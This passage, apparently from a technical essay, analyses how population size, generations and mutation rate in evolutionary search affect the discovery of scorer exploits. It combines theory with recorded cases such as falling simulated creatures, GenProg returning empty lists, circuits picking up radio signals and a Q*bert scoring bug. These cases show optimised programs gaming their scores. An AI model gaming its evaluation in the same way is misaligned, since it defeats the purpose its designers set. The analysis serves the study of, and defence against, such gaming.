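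Auger and Hansen used the finding to design a search that restarts with a larger population each time. They compared it with restarts at a constant small population on a standard set of 25 functions. The growing population did significantly better in 29 of the 60 test cases with many peaks and significantly worse in four. The two methods performed similarly on functions with a single peak.

This only appears to contradict what Lobo and Lima found, because the peaks in many such test functions follow a pattern. In the Rastrigin function, for example, small regular ripples cover a broad bowl, with the best point at the bottom. A large population can average out the ripples and follow the overall slope. When peaks are in random places, there is no overall slope to follow, so a larger population only adds starting points.

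Schönenberger and Beyer base a sizing model on this idea in *On a Population Sizing Model for Evolution Strategies in Multimodal Landscapes*. They treat the ripples as "frozen noise", which disturbs comparisons like random scoring noise but stays fixed at each point. From this they estimate the chance of reaching the best point and the population needed to do so. In such a model, a narrow exploit on the side of the bowl would be one more ripple, and a population large enough to average out the others would usually pass over it too. But the same averaging leads the search towards an exploit at the bottom of the bowl.

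## Finding an exploit by mutation: population size against number of generations

Most searches keep generating new candidates after the first generation, so an exploit that was missing from the starting population can still appear later. Suppose that each offspring has the same probability u of being the exploit, in every generation. (In the calculations on fragile peaks, u was the chance of flipping a single bit.) If a search produces N offspring in each of T generations, all of them miss with probability (1 − u)^(NT), so the chance of finding the exploit is

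1 − (1 − u)^(NT) ≈ 1 − e^(−uNT)

Population size and number of generations affect the chance of finding the exploit only through their product, the evaluation budget E. If each evaluation has a probability u of 1 in 100,000 of finding the exploit, a population of 100 has a 63% chance of finding it in 1,000 generations, and so does a population of 1,000 in 100 generations. A larger population therefore helps only if it increases the budget, as it does when the number of generations stays the same.

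In practice, u depends on which candidates the population already contains. For an exploit that needs 20 exact bits, a random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching them all. At a mutation rate of 1% per bit, a parent with 19 correct bits produces the exploit in about one of every 120 offspring, and a parent with 18 in about one of every 12,000. If u changes over time, the exponent uNT becomes N times the sum of u over all generations. The chance still depends only on the budget, provided population size does not affect u.

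An average value of u can also mislead. Suppose u is 2 in 100,000 in half of the runs and zero in the other half, where the population has settled too far from the exploit. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but with a budget of 100,000 evaluations, only 43% of runs now find the exploit.

### The Royal Staircase

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, worked out u for a search that improves in steps. In their Royal Staircase problem, a string consists of several blocks of k bits, and its score is 1 plus the number of consecutive all-ones blocks from the start of the string. The Royal Road problem R1 instead counts complete blocks anywhere in the string. In a Royal Staircase with four blocks of ten bits, the top score of 5 requires all 40 bits to be ones, which is true of about one random string in a trillion.

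The genetic algorithm starts with random strings and picks parents with probability proportional to score, so a string that scores 4 has, on average, 4/3 times as many offspring as one that scores 3. Mutation flips each bit with probability q, and there is no crossover. The string with the highest possible score represents the exploit, and the run stops when it appears.

The average score stays level for long periods and then rises suddenly. During each period, the population drifts across a plateau until a mutation completes the next block. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield call a connection from a plateau to a higher-scoring region a portal.

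They argue that many real problems look like this because many different candidates often get the same score. They also assume that each region has portals to a better one and that there are no local peaks, which is a strong assumption for exploits. The model doesn't apply to an exploit on an isolated peak, like those in Lobo and Lima's experiments.

### Why population size cancels out

To leave a plateau for good, the population has to meet three conditions:

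1. A candidate must have all the earlier blocks intact. The share of the population that does is P.
2. Mutation must complete the next block, which has probability P_a = (1 − (1 − q)^k)/(2^k − 1). The numerator is the chance that mutation changes the block at all. The denominator counts the other settings the block could change to, which the model treats as equally likely.
3. The descendants of the successful candidate must spread instead of dying out, which has probability π (not the number 3.14).

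The chance of this happening in a given generation is about N·P·P_a·π, so the plateau lasts 1/(N·P·P_a·π) generations on average. Each generation costs N evaluations, so the expected number of evaluations is

N/(N·P·P_a·π) = 1/(P·P_a·π)

Doubling the population halves the expected number of generations but doubles the computation each one takes, so the expected total stays the same. This holds only if P and π don't depend on N, which is roughly true unless the population is small. P results from a balance between selection, which multiplies intact candidates, and mutation, which damages them. π depends mainly on how much the next plateau raises the average score.

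The table applies their formulas to four blocks of ten bits with a mutation rate of 1.4%, which makes P_a about 1 in 7,800.

| Complete blocks | Share intact, P | Chance of spreading, π | Expected evaluations | Expected generations, N = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 77% | 10,100 | 67 |
| 1 | 74% | 45% | 23,200 | 155 |
| 2 | 48% | 27% | 60,300 | 402 |
| 3 | 26% | not needed | 29,600 | 197 |

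The last plateau is shorter than the one before because the run ends when the top string first appears. If the string also had to spread, π would be about 16% and the last plateau would take about 188,000 evaluations. Saving the best candidate ever scored therefore takes less than a sixth as many evaluations for this step as waiting for the exploit to spread.

### What the experiments measured

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield ran this case 500 times with a population of 150. The runs took 190,000 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation of 100,000. In one of their example runs, the top string first appeared after 270,000 evaluations and never became established.

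The expected evaluations in the table total 123,000, about a third less than the measured average. In a companion paper, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield report that the theory underestimates the minimum number of evaluations by 37% to 47% on their four test problems. They attribute this to the theory's assumption that incomplete blocks are independent. If one candidate's block is far from complete, its relatives' blocks probably are too, so many mutations fall in the same unpromising area.

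The theory predicts the effect of population size better. At low mutation rates, populations of different sizes need almost the same number of fitness evaluations, as the formula predicts. The theory also explains why runs vary so much. The wait on each plateau is approximately exponentially distributed, so its standard deviation is about equal to its mean. Combining the four waits gives a standard deviation of 58% of the mean total wait, close to the measured 53%.

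Runs vary so much that a handful cannot show which of two population sizes finds an exploit faster. Reliably detecting a 10% difference in the average computation needed would take roughly 440 runs at each size.

Adding crossover made little difference. The companion paper reports that runs with crossover found the top string slightly sooner, but the gain was often too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. During a plateau, the whole population descends from recent candidates with the same incomplete block, so there is usually no candidate from which crossover could copy the complete block.

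### Populations that are too small or too large

The number of evaluations needed does depend on N at the extremes. In experiments with four blocks of ten bits, mutation rates of 1.3% to 1.9% and populations of 50 to 320, the number rose steeply as the population fell towards 50. Above about 200, the number rose slowly with population size.

The steep rise occurs because a small population can lose its progress. With three complete blocks and a mutation rate of 1.4%, about 26% of candidates have all three intact. That is 39 candidates in a population of 150, but 13 in a population of 50. By chance, all 13 may leave no intact offspring, and the population then falls back to the previous plateau. If falling back is three times as likely as advancing, the population has to repeat the previous plateau three times on average.

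According to their formula for these losses, a population of 50 keeps its third block for about 130 generations on average but needs about 590 to find the fourth. A population of 150 keeps the third block for about 91,000 generations and needs only about 200 to find the fourth. The difference is so large because the time to a loss grows roughly exponentially with population size. Higher mutation rates leave fewer candidates intact, so the steep rise begins at a larger population.

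Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield give two reasons for the slow rise in large populations. The candidates on a plateau are related, so doubling their number does not quite halve the wait, but this effect is hard to calculate. A large population also takes longer to move to each new plateau, because the descendants of one successful candidate have to spread through the population. This takes a number of generations proportional to log N, so the number of evaluations it takes is proportional to N log N.

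At a mutation rate of 1.4%, their formula gives about 19,000 evaluations for spreading in a population of 150 and 46,000 in a population of 320. The difference is about 14% of the measured total number of evaluations, which is consistent with their description of the rise as barely discernible in these tests. In a population of 1,000, spreading would take about 173,000 evaluations, more than the predicted time on all four plateaus.

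The best population size was 60 in theory and about 140 in the experiments, with a mutation rate of 1.1% in both cases. The experiments don't identify the optimum precisely, because the search effort was so similar around it and varied so much between runs. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield conclude that a population that is too small is far more harmful than one that is too large. They estimate that below about 27 candidates, reaching the top string is practically impossible even at low mutation rates, because random sampling outweighs the difference in score between the last plateaus.

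### Mutation rates that no population can offset

A candidate with three complete blocks scores 4 and leaves 4/3 as many offspring as a candidate with two. But its offspring must also keep ten more bits intact, which happens with probability (1 − q)^10. The advantage disappears when

(4/3) · (1 − q)^10 = 1

which gives a mutation rate of about 2.8%. This is the error threshold, a term from the theory of molecular evolution. Above it, candidates with three complete blocks can't maintain themselves, so there are hardly any parents that could produce the fourth. The experiments confirmed that the search then almost never finds the top string, even with a very large population.

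A fragile exploit has a similar threshold after a search finds it. Mutation removes the candidates that lead to the exploit, so saving the best candidate ever scored helps only if the algorithm also breeds from it.

A common mutation rate is one bit flip per string on average, or 2.5% per bit for 40-bit strings. According to the companion paper, this is far too high for such a search, which works best at less than half that rate. Rates that are too low also increase the computation needed, because each candidate explores its surroundings more slowly. In the experiments, halving a rate that was already well below the optimum multiplied the computation by two to four. Population size made almost no difference at those rates.

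### Dividing 100,000 evaluations

Suppose a population has settled on the last plateau and the exploit needs a final block of 12 bits instead of ten. With a mutation rate of 1.4%, the chance that a given candidate produces the exploit, P·P_a, is almost exactly 1 in 100,000. The experimenter saves the exploit when it first appears, so it does not need to spread.

The table shows different ways to divide 100,000 evaluations. It is an original calculation based on van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's formulas, and the chance of discovery allows for time lost when the population falls back. The fourth column uses a standard formula for random drift to give the average number of bits by which the final blocks of two intact candidates differ. Two unrelated blocks would differ in six bits on average.

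| Population | Generations | Average generations before falling back | Bits that differ | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 26 | 1.4 | under 2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 130 | 2.5 | 14% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,900 | 3.6 | 58% |
| 200 | 500 | 3 million | 4.5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | practically never | 5.6 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 20 | practically never | 5.9 | 63% |

With 100 or more candidates, a fiftyfold change in population size barely affects the chance of discovery, but it greatly changes the elapsed time if the experimenter can score a whole generation at once. At one minute per generation, 1,000 generations take almost 17 hours and 20 generations take 20 minutes. The larger populations are also more varied, which could help find a different loophole elsewhere in the search space.

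Starting from random strings would change the result. By their formula, the first three blocks take about 25·ln N generations in total to spread through a population of size N. A population of 200 would need about 130 of its 500 generations. A population of 1,000 would need about 170 but has only 100, and a population of 5,000 would need more than 200 but has only 20. For a single rare improvement, the split between population size and number of generations hardly matters, but an exploit that requires several improvements in sequence also needs enough generations for each of them to spread.

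### Results from runtime theory

Researchers in runtime theory prove how the number of evaluations grows with the length of the string, n. One of the simplest algorithms they study keeps a single parent and makes λ mutated copies in each generation. The best copy replaces the parent unless it scores worse. *On the Choice of Offspring Population Size in Evolutionary Algorithms* (De Jong, Jansen and Wegener, 2004) examines the effect of λ.

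If the parent stays the same until the exploit appears, the expected number of evaluations is

λ/(1 − (1 − u)^λ) ≈ 1/u + λ/2

The extra λ/2 arises because the algorithm finishes scoring a generation even if an early copy is the exploit. The approximation holds while λ is well below 1/u. Increasing λ adds little scoring until each generation has a substantial chance of producing the exploit. With u at 1 in 100,000, making 1,000 copies per generation raises the expected number of copies scored by only 0.5%, while making 100,000 raises it by 58%.

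The proofs show the same pattern for a series of improvements. On LeadingOnes, the score is the number of ones before the first zero, as on a Royal Staircase with one-bit blocks. *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) gives the expected number of generations as proportional to n²/λ + n. The expected number of evaluations is then proportional to n² + λn, so λ can rise to about n before the number of evaluations increases much. By direct calculation for 100 bits and a mutation rate of 1%, producing 100 offspring per generation instead of one increases the expected number of evaluations by at most about a third.

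When the score counts ones, the number of generations falls in proportion to λ only while λ is at most slightly larger than log n. Early improvements are so easy to find that one generation contains many, and the algorithm can use only the best. *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) reports that one offspring per generation needs the fewest evaluations on both problems, but that larger numbers do much less harm on LeadingOnes. Searching for a rare exploit resembles LeadingOnes in that most offspring do not improve on their parent.

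With many offspring, the best one may gain several points at once. *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the (μ+λ) EA* (2018) shows this for an algorithm with several parents, on the task of maximizing the number of ones in a bit string. The benefit grows very slowly with the number of offspring. Even with a million offspring per parent, the bound in the proof guarantees a reasonable chance of gaining only two points per generation while the score is still low.

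These algorithms never lose their best candidate. If an algorithm discards all parents, the number of offspring per parent becomes critical. At a mutation rate of 1/n, about one offspring in e ≈ 2.72 is an exact copy, so each parent needs more than 2.72 offspring on average to replace itself. According to *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019), an algorithm clearly below this ratio takes exponentially long even to maximise the number of ones. When the ratio is clearly higher, discarding the parents makes little difference if there are enough offspring, because copies of the parents reappear. An algorithm with 100 parents needs more than about 272 offspring per generation. Doubling both numbers doesn't move it across the threshold, so this condition resembles the error threshold.

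Producing more offspring per generation can become the better choice when scores are noisy. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) reports this benefit for an algorithm that combines mutation with crossover.

### When population size changes where the search goes

All these results concern searches whose route to the exploit does not depend on N. The tiny-basin problem is different because strings that open with two zeros outscore all others outside the basin of the exploit, which is the string of all ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm done by large populations to competition from these strings.

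A single random candidate has a 25% chance of starting with two ones. If it does, and the strings are 100 bits long, it has roughly a 90% chance of reaching the exploit's basin before a mutation turns both ones into zeros. A population of ten has a 94% chance of containing at least one string that starts with two zeros, and copies of that string soon replace all the others. Mutation would then have to change a long run of bits at once to reach the basin, so u is practically zero.

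A fixed budget of evaluations does not explain the large population's failure, because Chen and colleagues count generations and a large population gets more evaluations in each one. They proved this failure for populations of at least the order of n/ln n. For populations of at most the order of ln n, the chance of success may be small, but many independent runs can make up for it. An experimenter looking for this kind of exploit should therefore divide a large population into separate small ones. They also suggest that crossover or larger mutations might allow a trapped population to escape, but did not analyse either.

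In *On the Choice of the Population Size*, Storch constructed functions with the opposite property, where removing a single candidate from the parent population makes an efficient search enormously long. He proved that such a function exists for every feasible population size. Both results depend on specially designed problems, so they don't show how often real exploits behave either way.

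## Exploits that need several changes before they pay

Some exploits raise fitness only after two or more separate changes. Suppose a program must open the file of target outputs before it can overwrite them. A program that opens the file without overwriting anything scores no better than before, and scores worse if the extra instruction breaks something. Selection doesn't favour this first change, so the search can't reach the full exploit one improvement at a time.

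Population geneticists call this problem crossing a fitness valley, or a plateau if the intermediate is harmless. They have worked out how the speed of crossing depends on population size.

### Two routes across the valley

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways a population that reproduces without crossover can cross a fitness valley.

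In sequential fixation, the half-exploit takes over the population by luck, and a later mutation completes it. This is common only in small populations. A harmless half-exploit takes over a population of size N with probability 1/N, and the chance for a harmful one falls roughly exponentially as N grows.

In stochastic tunnelling, a few candidates carry the half-exploit, and one of their offspring gets the missing change before the half-exploit either takes over the population or dies out. Most families descended from a candidate with the half-exploit disappear within a few generations. If the half-exploit is harmless, though, about one family in T lasts for T generations and grows to about T members. By then it has produced about T² candidates, each with a chance of completing the exploit, so the few long-lived families produce most of the successes.

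The rates depend on four quantities:

- μ₀ is the chance that an offspring gains the first change.
- μ₁ is the chance that an offspring of a half-exploit gains the second.
- δ is the fraction of its reproductive rate that a half-exploit loses (not the failure probability, as before).
- s is the fraction that the complete exploit gains.

The table gives the average wait, with π as 3.14. In the table, a half-exploit is harmless if δ is well below 2√(μ₁s) and harmful if δ is well above that. The number of evaluations is N times the wait.

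| Half-exploit | Population size | Main route | Generations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | below 1/√(μ₁s) | fixation | 1/μ₀ | N/μ₀ |
| Harmless | from there to 1/μ₀ | tunnelling | 1/(Nμ₀√(μ₁s)) | 1/(μ₀√(μ₁s)) |
| Harmless | above 1/μ₀ | tunnelling | √(π/(2Nμ₀μ₁s)) | √(πN/(2μ₀μ₁s)) |
| Harmful | below ln(δ²/(μ₁s))/δ | fixation | (e^(Nδ) − 1)/(Nμ₀δ) | (e^(Nδ) − 1)/(μ₀δ) |
| Harmful | above that | tunnelling | δ/(Nμ₀μ₁s) | δ/(μ₀μ₁s) |

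The second change takes another 1/(Nμ₁(s + δ)) generations to fix. In extremely large populations, complete exploits appear almost at once, and the computation needed then grows roughly in proportion to N.

Weissman and colleagues checked the theory against 500 simulated runs at each setting. It matched the simulations closely except near N = 1/μ₀ with harmless intermediates, where it was accurate only to within about 30%.

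### A worked example

Suppose each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each offspring, and the complete exploit raises fitness by 10%. The half-exploit is either harmless or lowers fitness by 10%. The next table is an original calculation from the formulas above.

| Population | Generations, harmless | Evaluations, harmless | Generations, harmful | Evaluations, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
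| 20 | 1,500 | 30,000 | 3,400 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 125,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 400,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

When the half-exploit is harmful, increasing the population from 20 candidates to 100 makes the search take more generations as well as more evaluations. The half-exploit can no longer take over by luck, and 100 candidates are still too few for tunnelling to happen often. Beyond 100, the number of evaluations stays the same, so the number of generations is inversely proportional to N.

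Over 1,000 generations, a search has about a 21% chance of finding the exploit with 20 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. With 10,000, it is almost certain to find it. With a fixed budget of 100,000 evaluations, the chance is about 77% with 20 candidates and 10% with 100 or 1,000. It drops to about 4% with 10,000, because the budget then covers only ten generations, which leaves little time for the second change.

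These figures count evaluations until the complete exploit spreads, and only about one new copy in ten does. When the half-exploit is harmful and the population is 100 or more, saving the first copy instead of waiting for one to spread reduces the average number of evaluations needed from a million to about 110,000.

The number of changes matters much less if the intermediates are harmless. Adding a third change with the same 1-in-1,000 chance then multiplies the search effort needed for tunnelling by about 3, provided the population has well over 300 candidates. If each intermediate lowers fitness by 10%, the third change multiplies that effort by 100.

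Crossover can help by joining two half-exploits from different parents, but it can also split a complete exploit. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) found that a low rate of recombination can shorten the wait for a complete exploit by up to several orders of magnitude. Recombination slows the search when the rate at which it separates the two changes exceeds roughly the exploit's fitness advantage. If the population is large, recombination is frequent, and a half-exploit substantially lowers fitness, the wait grows exponentially with population size.

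Many genetic algorithms probably exceed that limit. With a crossover probability of 0.7, as in Lobo and Lima's experiments, a single cut in a 100-bit string separates changes 15 positions apart in about 11% of matings, which is more than the 10% advantage in the example.

### When an easier improvement competes

In the example, the exploit is the only way to raise the score. In most searches, some other change raises the score immediately, and candidates with that change may take over the population before any candidate completes the exploit.

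Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled a population that can take either a single improvement or a two-step path across a fitness valley to something better, but not both. They compared their theory with 1,000 simulations at each setting. Mid-sized populations were the most likely to take the single improvement. Small ones sometimes crossed the valley by drift, and very large ones often produced the double change before the single improvement had taken over.

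Suppose the worked example also contains a rival that needs one change, with the same 1-in-1,000 chance, and is worth 5%. By their formulas, the two-step exploit wins about 12% of the time with ten candidates and only 2% to 3% with 20 to 100. Its chance is about 13% with 1,000 candidates and 74% with 10,000. (Their model replaces a whole generation at once, which makes drift weaker than in the formulas of Weissman and colleagues, so the low point comes at a smaller population.)

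A larger population helps here, but repeating a small search takes fewer evaluations. Twenty independent runs of ten candidates each would have about a 93% chance of finding the exploit at least once and would use about 120,000 evaluations in total, while a single run of 10,000 candidates uses roughly a million.

Splitting a population speeds up valley crossing significantly only if each isolated part is small enough for sequential fixation to dominate, as Bitbol and Schwab (2014) show in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*. In the example with the rival, splitting the population of 1,000 candidates into ten parts of 100 would therefore gain little.

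### How large populations get trapped

A small population can also have an advantage when some path to the best candidate raises fitness at every step. Jain, Krug and Park (2010), in *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes*, studied a problem with three possible changes. One raises fitness by 5% immediately, but adding either of the others then lowers it. The other two each raise it by only 2% at first, but a population that starts with one of them can keep improving with each change until it has all three, for a total gain of about 6%.

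The mutation rate was 1 in 100,000 per position. With 1,000 candidates, 11 of 20 runs became trapped at the 5% peak, compared with 19 of 20 runs with 10,000 candidates. After 10,000 generations, the smaller population had the higher average fitness, although it had used a tenth as many evaluations.

The larger population gets trapped because it produces many mutations at once. While a 2% change is still spreading, a candidate with the 5% change usually appears and overtakes it. In a small population, the 2% change often finishes spreading before such a candidate can overtake it. A small population has about a 56% chance of being trapped, and this chance approaches 100% as N grows.

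If the candidate with all three changes is the exploit, the larger population is more likely to miss it. But if the 5% change is the exploit and the candidate with all three changes is the intended solution, the larger population is more likely to end up with the exploit.

The advantage of small populations is temporary. A trapped population can still cross the valley by tunnelling, and a larger one does so sooner. By the formula Jain and colleagues use, a population of 10,000 candidates takes about 250,000 generations to escape, and one of 1,000 takes ten times as long. Few searches run long enough for a population of either size to escape this way.

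Whether a larger population does better also depends on the problem. Jain and colleagues generated 10,000 three-position problems with random fitness values. Averaged over all of them, larger populations had higher fitness at every stage. But when they placed the best candidate as far as possible from the start, a population did better at some stage than one ten times its size on 20% to 30% of the individual problems. Without that restriction, the share was about half that. *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* reports simulations on 50 rugged landscapes, in which medium-sized populations beat large ones in 2% to 54% of runs, depending on the landscape.

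In *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008) evolved *E. coli* for 500 generations in populations of about 500,000 or 25 million. The large populations adapted faster in a simple medium with one sugar, but the small ones reached higher fitness in a complex medium. Of the 12 small populations they tracked over time in the complex medium, three ended up fitter than the best large one. Those three had improved less than the other small populations after 100 generations, which fits the idea that a modest first step can lead to a higher peak. However, nobody had mapped the peaks in either medium, and there were only six large populations in each.

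The population size that does best early on may not do best in the long run. In *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (2023), Servajean and Bitbol examined the first fitness peak a population reaches from a random start when mutations are rare. In several kinds of landscape with few peaks, the average height of this first peak was often greatest at an intermediate population size. Average fitness after a very long time, however, always rose with population size.

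### Small populations of digital organisms

*Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) reports the clearest test with evolving programs. The study used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs compete for processor time. Programs copy themselves faster if they can perform any of nine logic operations on binary numbers, and each operation requires a suitable sequence of instructions.

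The researchers ran 100 populations at each of several sizes, from ten to 10,000 programs, for 250,000 generations. All populations started from a program with 15 instructions, just enough to copy itself. Insertions and deletions were equally common.

| Population | Median program length | Median operations learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 4 |
| 100 | not given here | 0 |
| 1,000 | not given here | 1 |
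| 10,000 | 36 | 1 |

The populations of ten produced about 2.5 million programs each, a thousandth as many as the populations of 10,000. Their programs grew longer largely by accumulating slightly harmful insertions, which later mutations could turn into useful code. The largest populations usually accumulated only beneficial insertions, which were rare.

These medians exclude extinct populations. Of the 100 populations of ten, 47 died out, but at least 27 survived and evolved the ability to perform four or more operations. Populations died out when their programs grew long and accumulated so many harmful mutations that none of their offspring could reproduce. A standard genetic algorithm fills every generation, so its population cannot go extinct, but its candidates could deteriorate in a similar way.

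Longer programs also mutate more often, which might explain the result even if the extra code had no other benefit. LaBar and Adami tested this by holding the mutation rate per program constant. The populations of ten then evolved a median of two operations, still more than populations of any other size, and none went extinct. The higher mutation rate therefore accounted for part of the advantage.

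Tiny populations lost their advantage when deletions were nine times as common as insertions. Under those conditions, the median number of operations learned was above zero only in the largest populations. LaBar and Adami also think the advantage probably depends on starting with a minimal program. If the ancestor had spare code, larger populations would probably learn faster because they try more mutations. A search that starts with full-length candidates may therefore gain nothing from a tiny population.

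Another artificial-life system gave the opposite result. In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, larger populations usually improved faster and reached a higher plateau, but increasing the size beyond about 1,000 made little difference. Each curve was an average of only ten populations.

### How the scorer treats half an exploit

If the scorer gives substantial partial credit for half an exploit, there is no fitness valley. Selection spreads the half-exploit, and the search then needs only one more change, as on a Royal Staircase. Very small credits and penalties make little difference. In the worked example, a half-exploit that changes reproductive rate by much less than 1% behaves as if it were neutral.

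A half-exploit is often harmless when the score counts passed tests, because extra code that breaks no test leaves the score unchanged. The population can then carry many half-exploits at once. The chance of success also rises if several second changes could complete the exploit. Weissman and colleagues show that M equally likely ways to complete it raise the tunnelling rate by a factor of √M if the intermediate is harmless and M if it is harmful.

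How much a lost point reduces a candidate's offspring depends on the selection rule as well as the scorer. In pairwise tournaments, a rare candidate leaves an average of 2w copies before mutation, where w is its chance of winning a comparison. If all the other candidates have the same score, a half-exploit that loses one point almost never wins, so it leaves almost no offspring. If the candidates vary in 21 parts, a half-exploit that lowers the score by σ, the standard deviation of one part's contribution, still wins about 44% of its comparisons and leaves about 0.87 copies. This disadvantage of about 13% is close to the harmful case in the worked example.

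Random differences in success can make fitness valleys easier to cross. According to *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, when fitness differences among genetically identical individuals last for several generations, they weaken selection against harmful intermediates. A search that stores a candidate's first noisy score and never re-evaluates the candidate might have a similar effect, because a half-exploit that got a lucky score would keep that score.

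A replacement rule that keeps only the best N from parents and offspring can remove a penalised half-exploit before it reproduces. If it never reproduces, both changes must occur in the same offspring. In the worked example, the chance of this is one in a million per evaluation, and establishing the exploit takes about ten million evaluations, whatever the population size. If the half-exploit carries no penalty and the population is 100, it takes about 100,000. A designer who can recognise the first step of a loophole, such as opening the file of target outputs, can therefore penalise that step alone and make the whole exploit take about a hundred times as many evaluations to establish.

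## What recorded exploits in evolved creatures, circuits and programs show

To test the models against real exploits, we need to know each search's population size, its number of generations, and how many runs did and did not find the exploit. Few accounts give all of these. Most of the stories Lehman and colleagues collected describe the exploit and how the experimenters closed the loophole. For some, the original experimenters also reported how they ran the search.

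### Falling creatures, stopped aircraft and empty lists

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. A land creature's score was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would walk or crawl, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over instead. Some added a somersault to travel further.

Sims typically used a population of 300, kept the best fifth in each generation, and ran the search for 50 to 100 generations, which is at most 15,000 to 30,000 evaluations. Finding the exploit of falling over probably didn't take many, because its basin of attraction is broad. When a rigid pole of height h falls, its centre moves sideways by about h/2, which over ten seconds is an average speed of about h/20 per second. Every increase in height raises the score, just as every extra 1 does when the score is the number of 1s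 in a bit string. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle on the ground before measuring its speed.

His simulator had other flaws. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the physics calculation gave them free energy. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug of this kind. His populations were modest, but he didn't say how many runs found each bug.

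Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but the search occasionally produced a tall, motionless tower. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled head first so that the foot swung into the air.

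Robert Feldt's aircraft-braking programs got perfect scores through a numerical overflow that was easy to trigger. The score penalised mechanical stress, but the simulator sometimes recorded an enormous braking force as zero. Any program that braked violently enough therefore had a chance of a perfect score, which would explain why the exploit appeared so early.

GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software, also found a simple exploit. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

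### Circuits that amplified radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady alternating signal. Layzell used a board with ten transistors and a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect them in many ways (the switch count is from *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues). A genetic algorithm set the switches, and the score came from measuring the real circuit.

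The target was an oscillation at 25 kHz. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that a random circuit is very unlikely to meet, and preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was just noise.

With this partial credit, 10 of 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond measurement to pass for an oscillation. The partial credit, which Layzell added to guide the search towards oscillators, also led it to these exploits.

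The exploit needed an amplifier and an aerial. Amplification earned points from the start, so selection could improve it gradually. The aerial consisted of circuit board tracks connected to an open switch with very high resistance. Many circuits that did not oscillate also responded to a hand held nearby, which suggests that high input resistance was common. In Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), Bird guesses that "one sudden key mutation" made it possible to pick up radio signals. That could fit with gradual improvement if selection first produced amplifiers and a single change then connected one to an aerial.

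Some of the successful oscillators may also count as exploits, depending on whether Layzell wanted oscillators that worked elsewhere. At least one stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and replacing the transistors of a typical circuit with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%.

### A bug in Q*bert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a central network with about 1.7 million parameters. Each copy played one game, and the central network moved towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies.

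In Q*bert, a character changes the colour of platforms by jumping on them. One trained network completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. For unknown reasons, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million points. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous best score was about 24,000 and that even the game's original developers did not know about the bug.

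Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran this version of the algorithm three times on Q*bert and tested each final network in 30 games. The networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. The network that used the exploit succeeded with it in only 8 of its 30 games, and eight scores of nearly a million are enough to account for the first average. The other two runs evidently ended without the exploit.

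The algorithm's weighting of its 50 best copies helps explain how such an unreliable exploit could take hold. Its formula gives the top copy about 8% of the total weight, so a single copy that triggers the bug can move the centre about 8% of the way towards itself. If the centre reaches a network that triggers the bug in 8 of 30 games, and the random changes do not break the exploit, about 213 of the 798 copies should trigger it in each generation, which is more than enough to fill all 50 places.

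### Run settings and discovery rates

The table lists the figures for these cases, with "unknown" where the accounts named above do not give one. The settings for the falling creatures are those Sims typically used, and may not exactly match those of the runs that found the exploit.

| Exploit | Population | Generations | Evaluations per run | Runs | Runs with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
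| Creatures that fall over | 300 | 50 to 100 | up to 15,000 to 30,000 | unknown | unknown |
| Tower-shaped jumpers | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Overflow in aircraft braking | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
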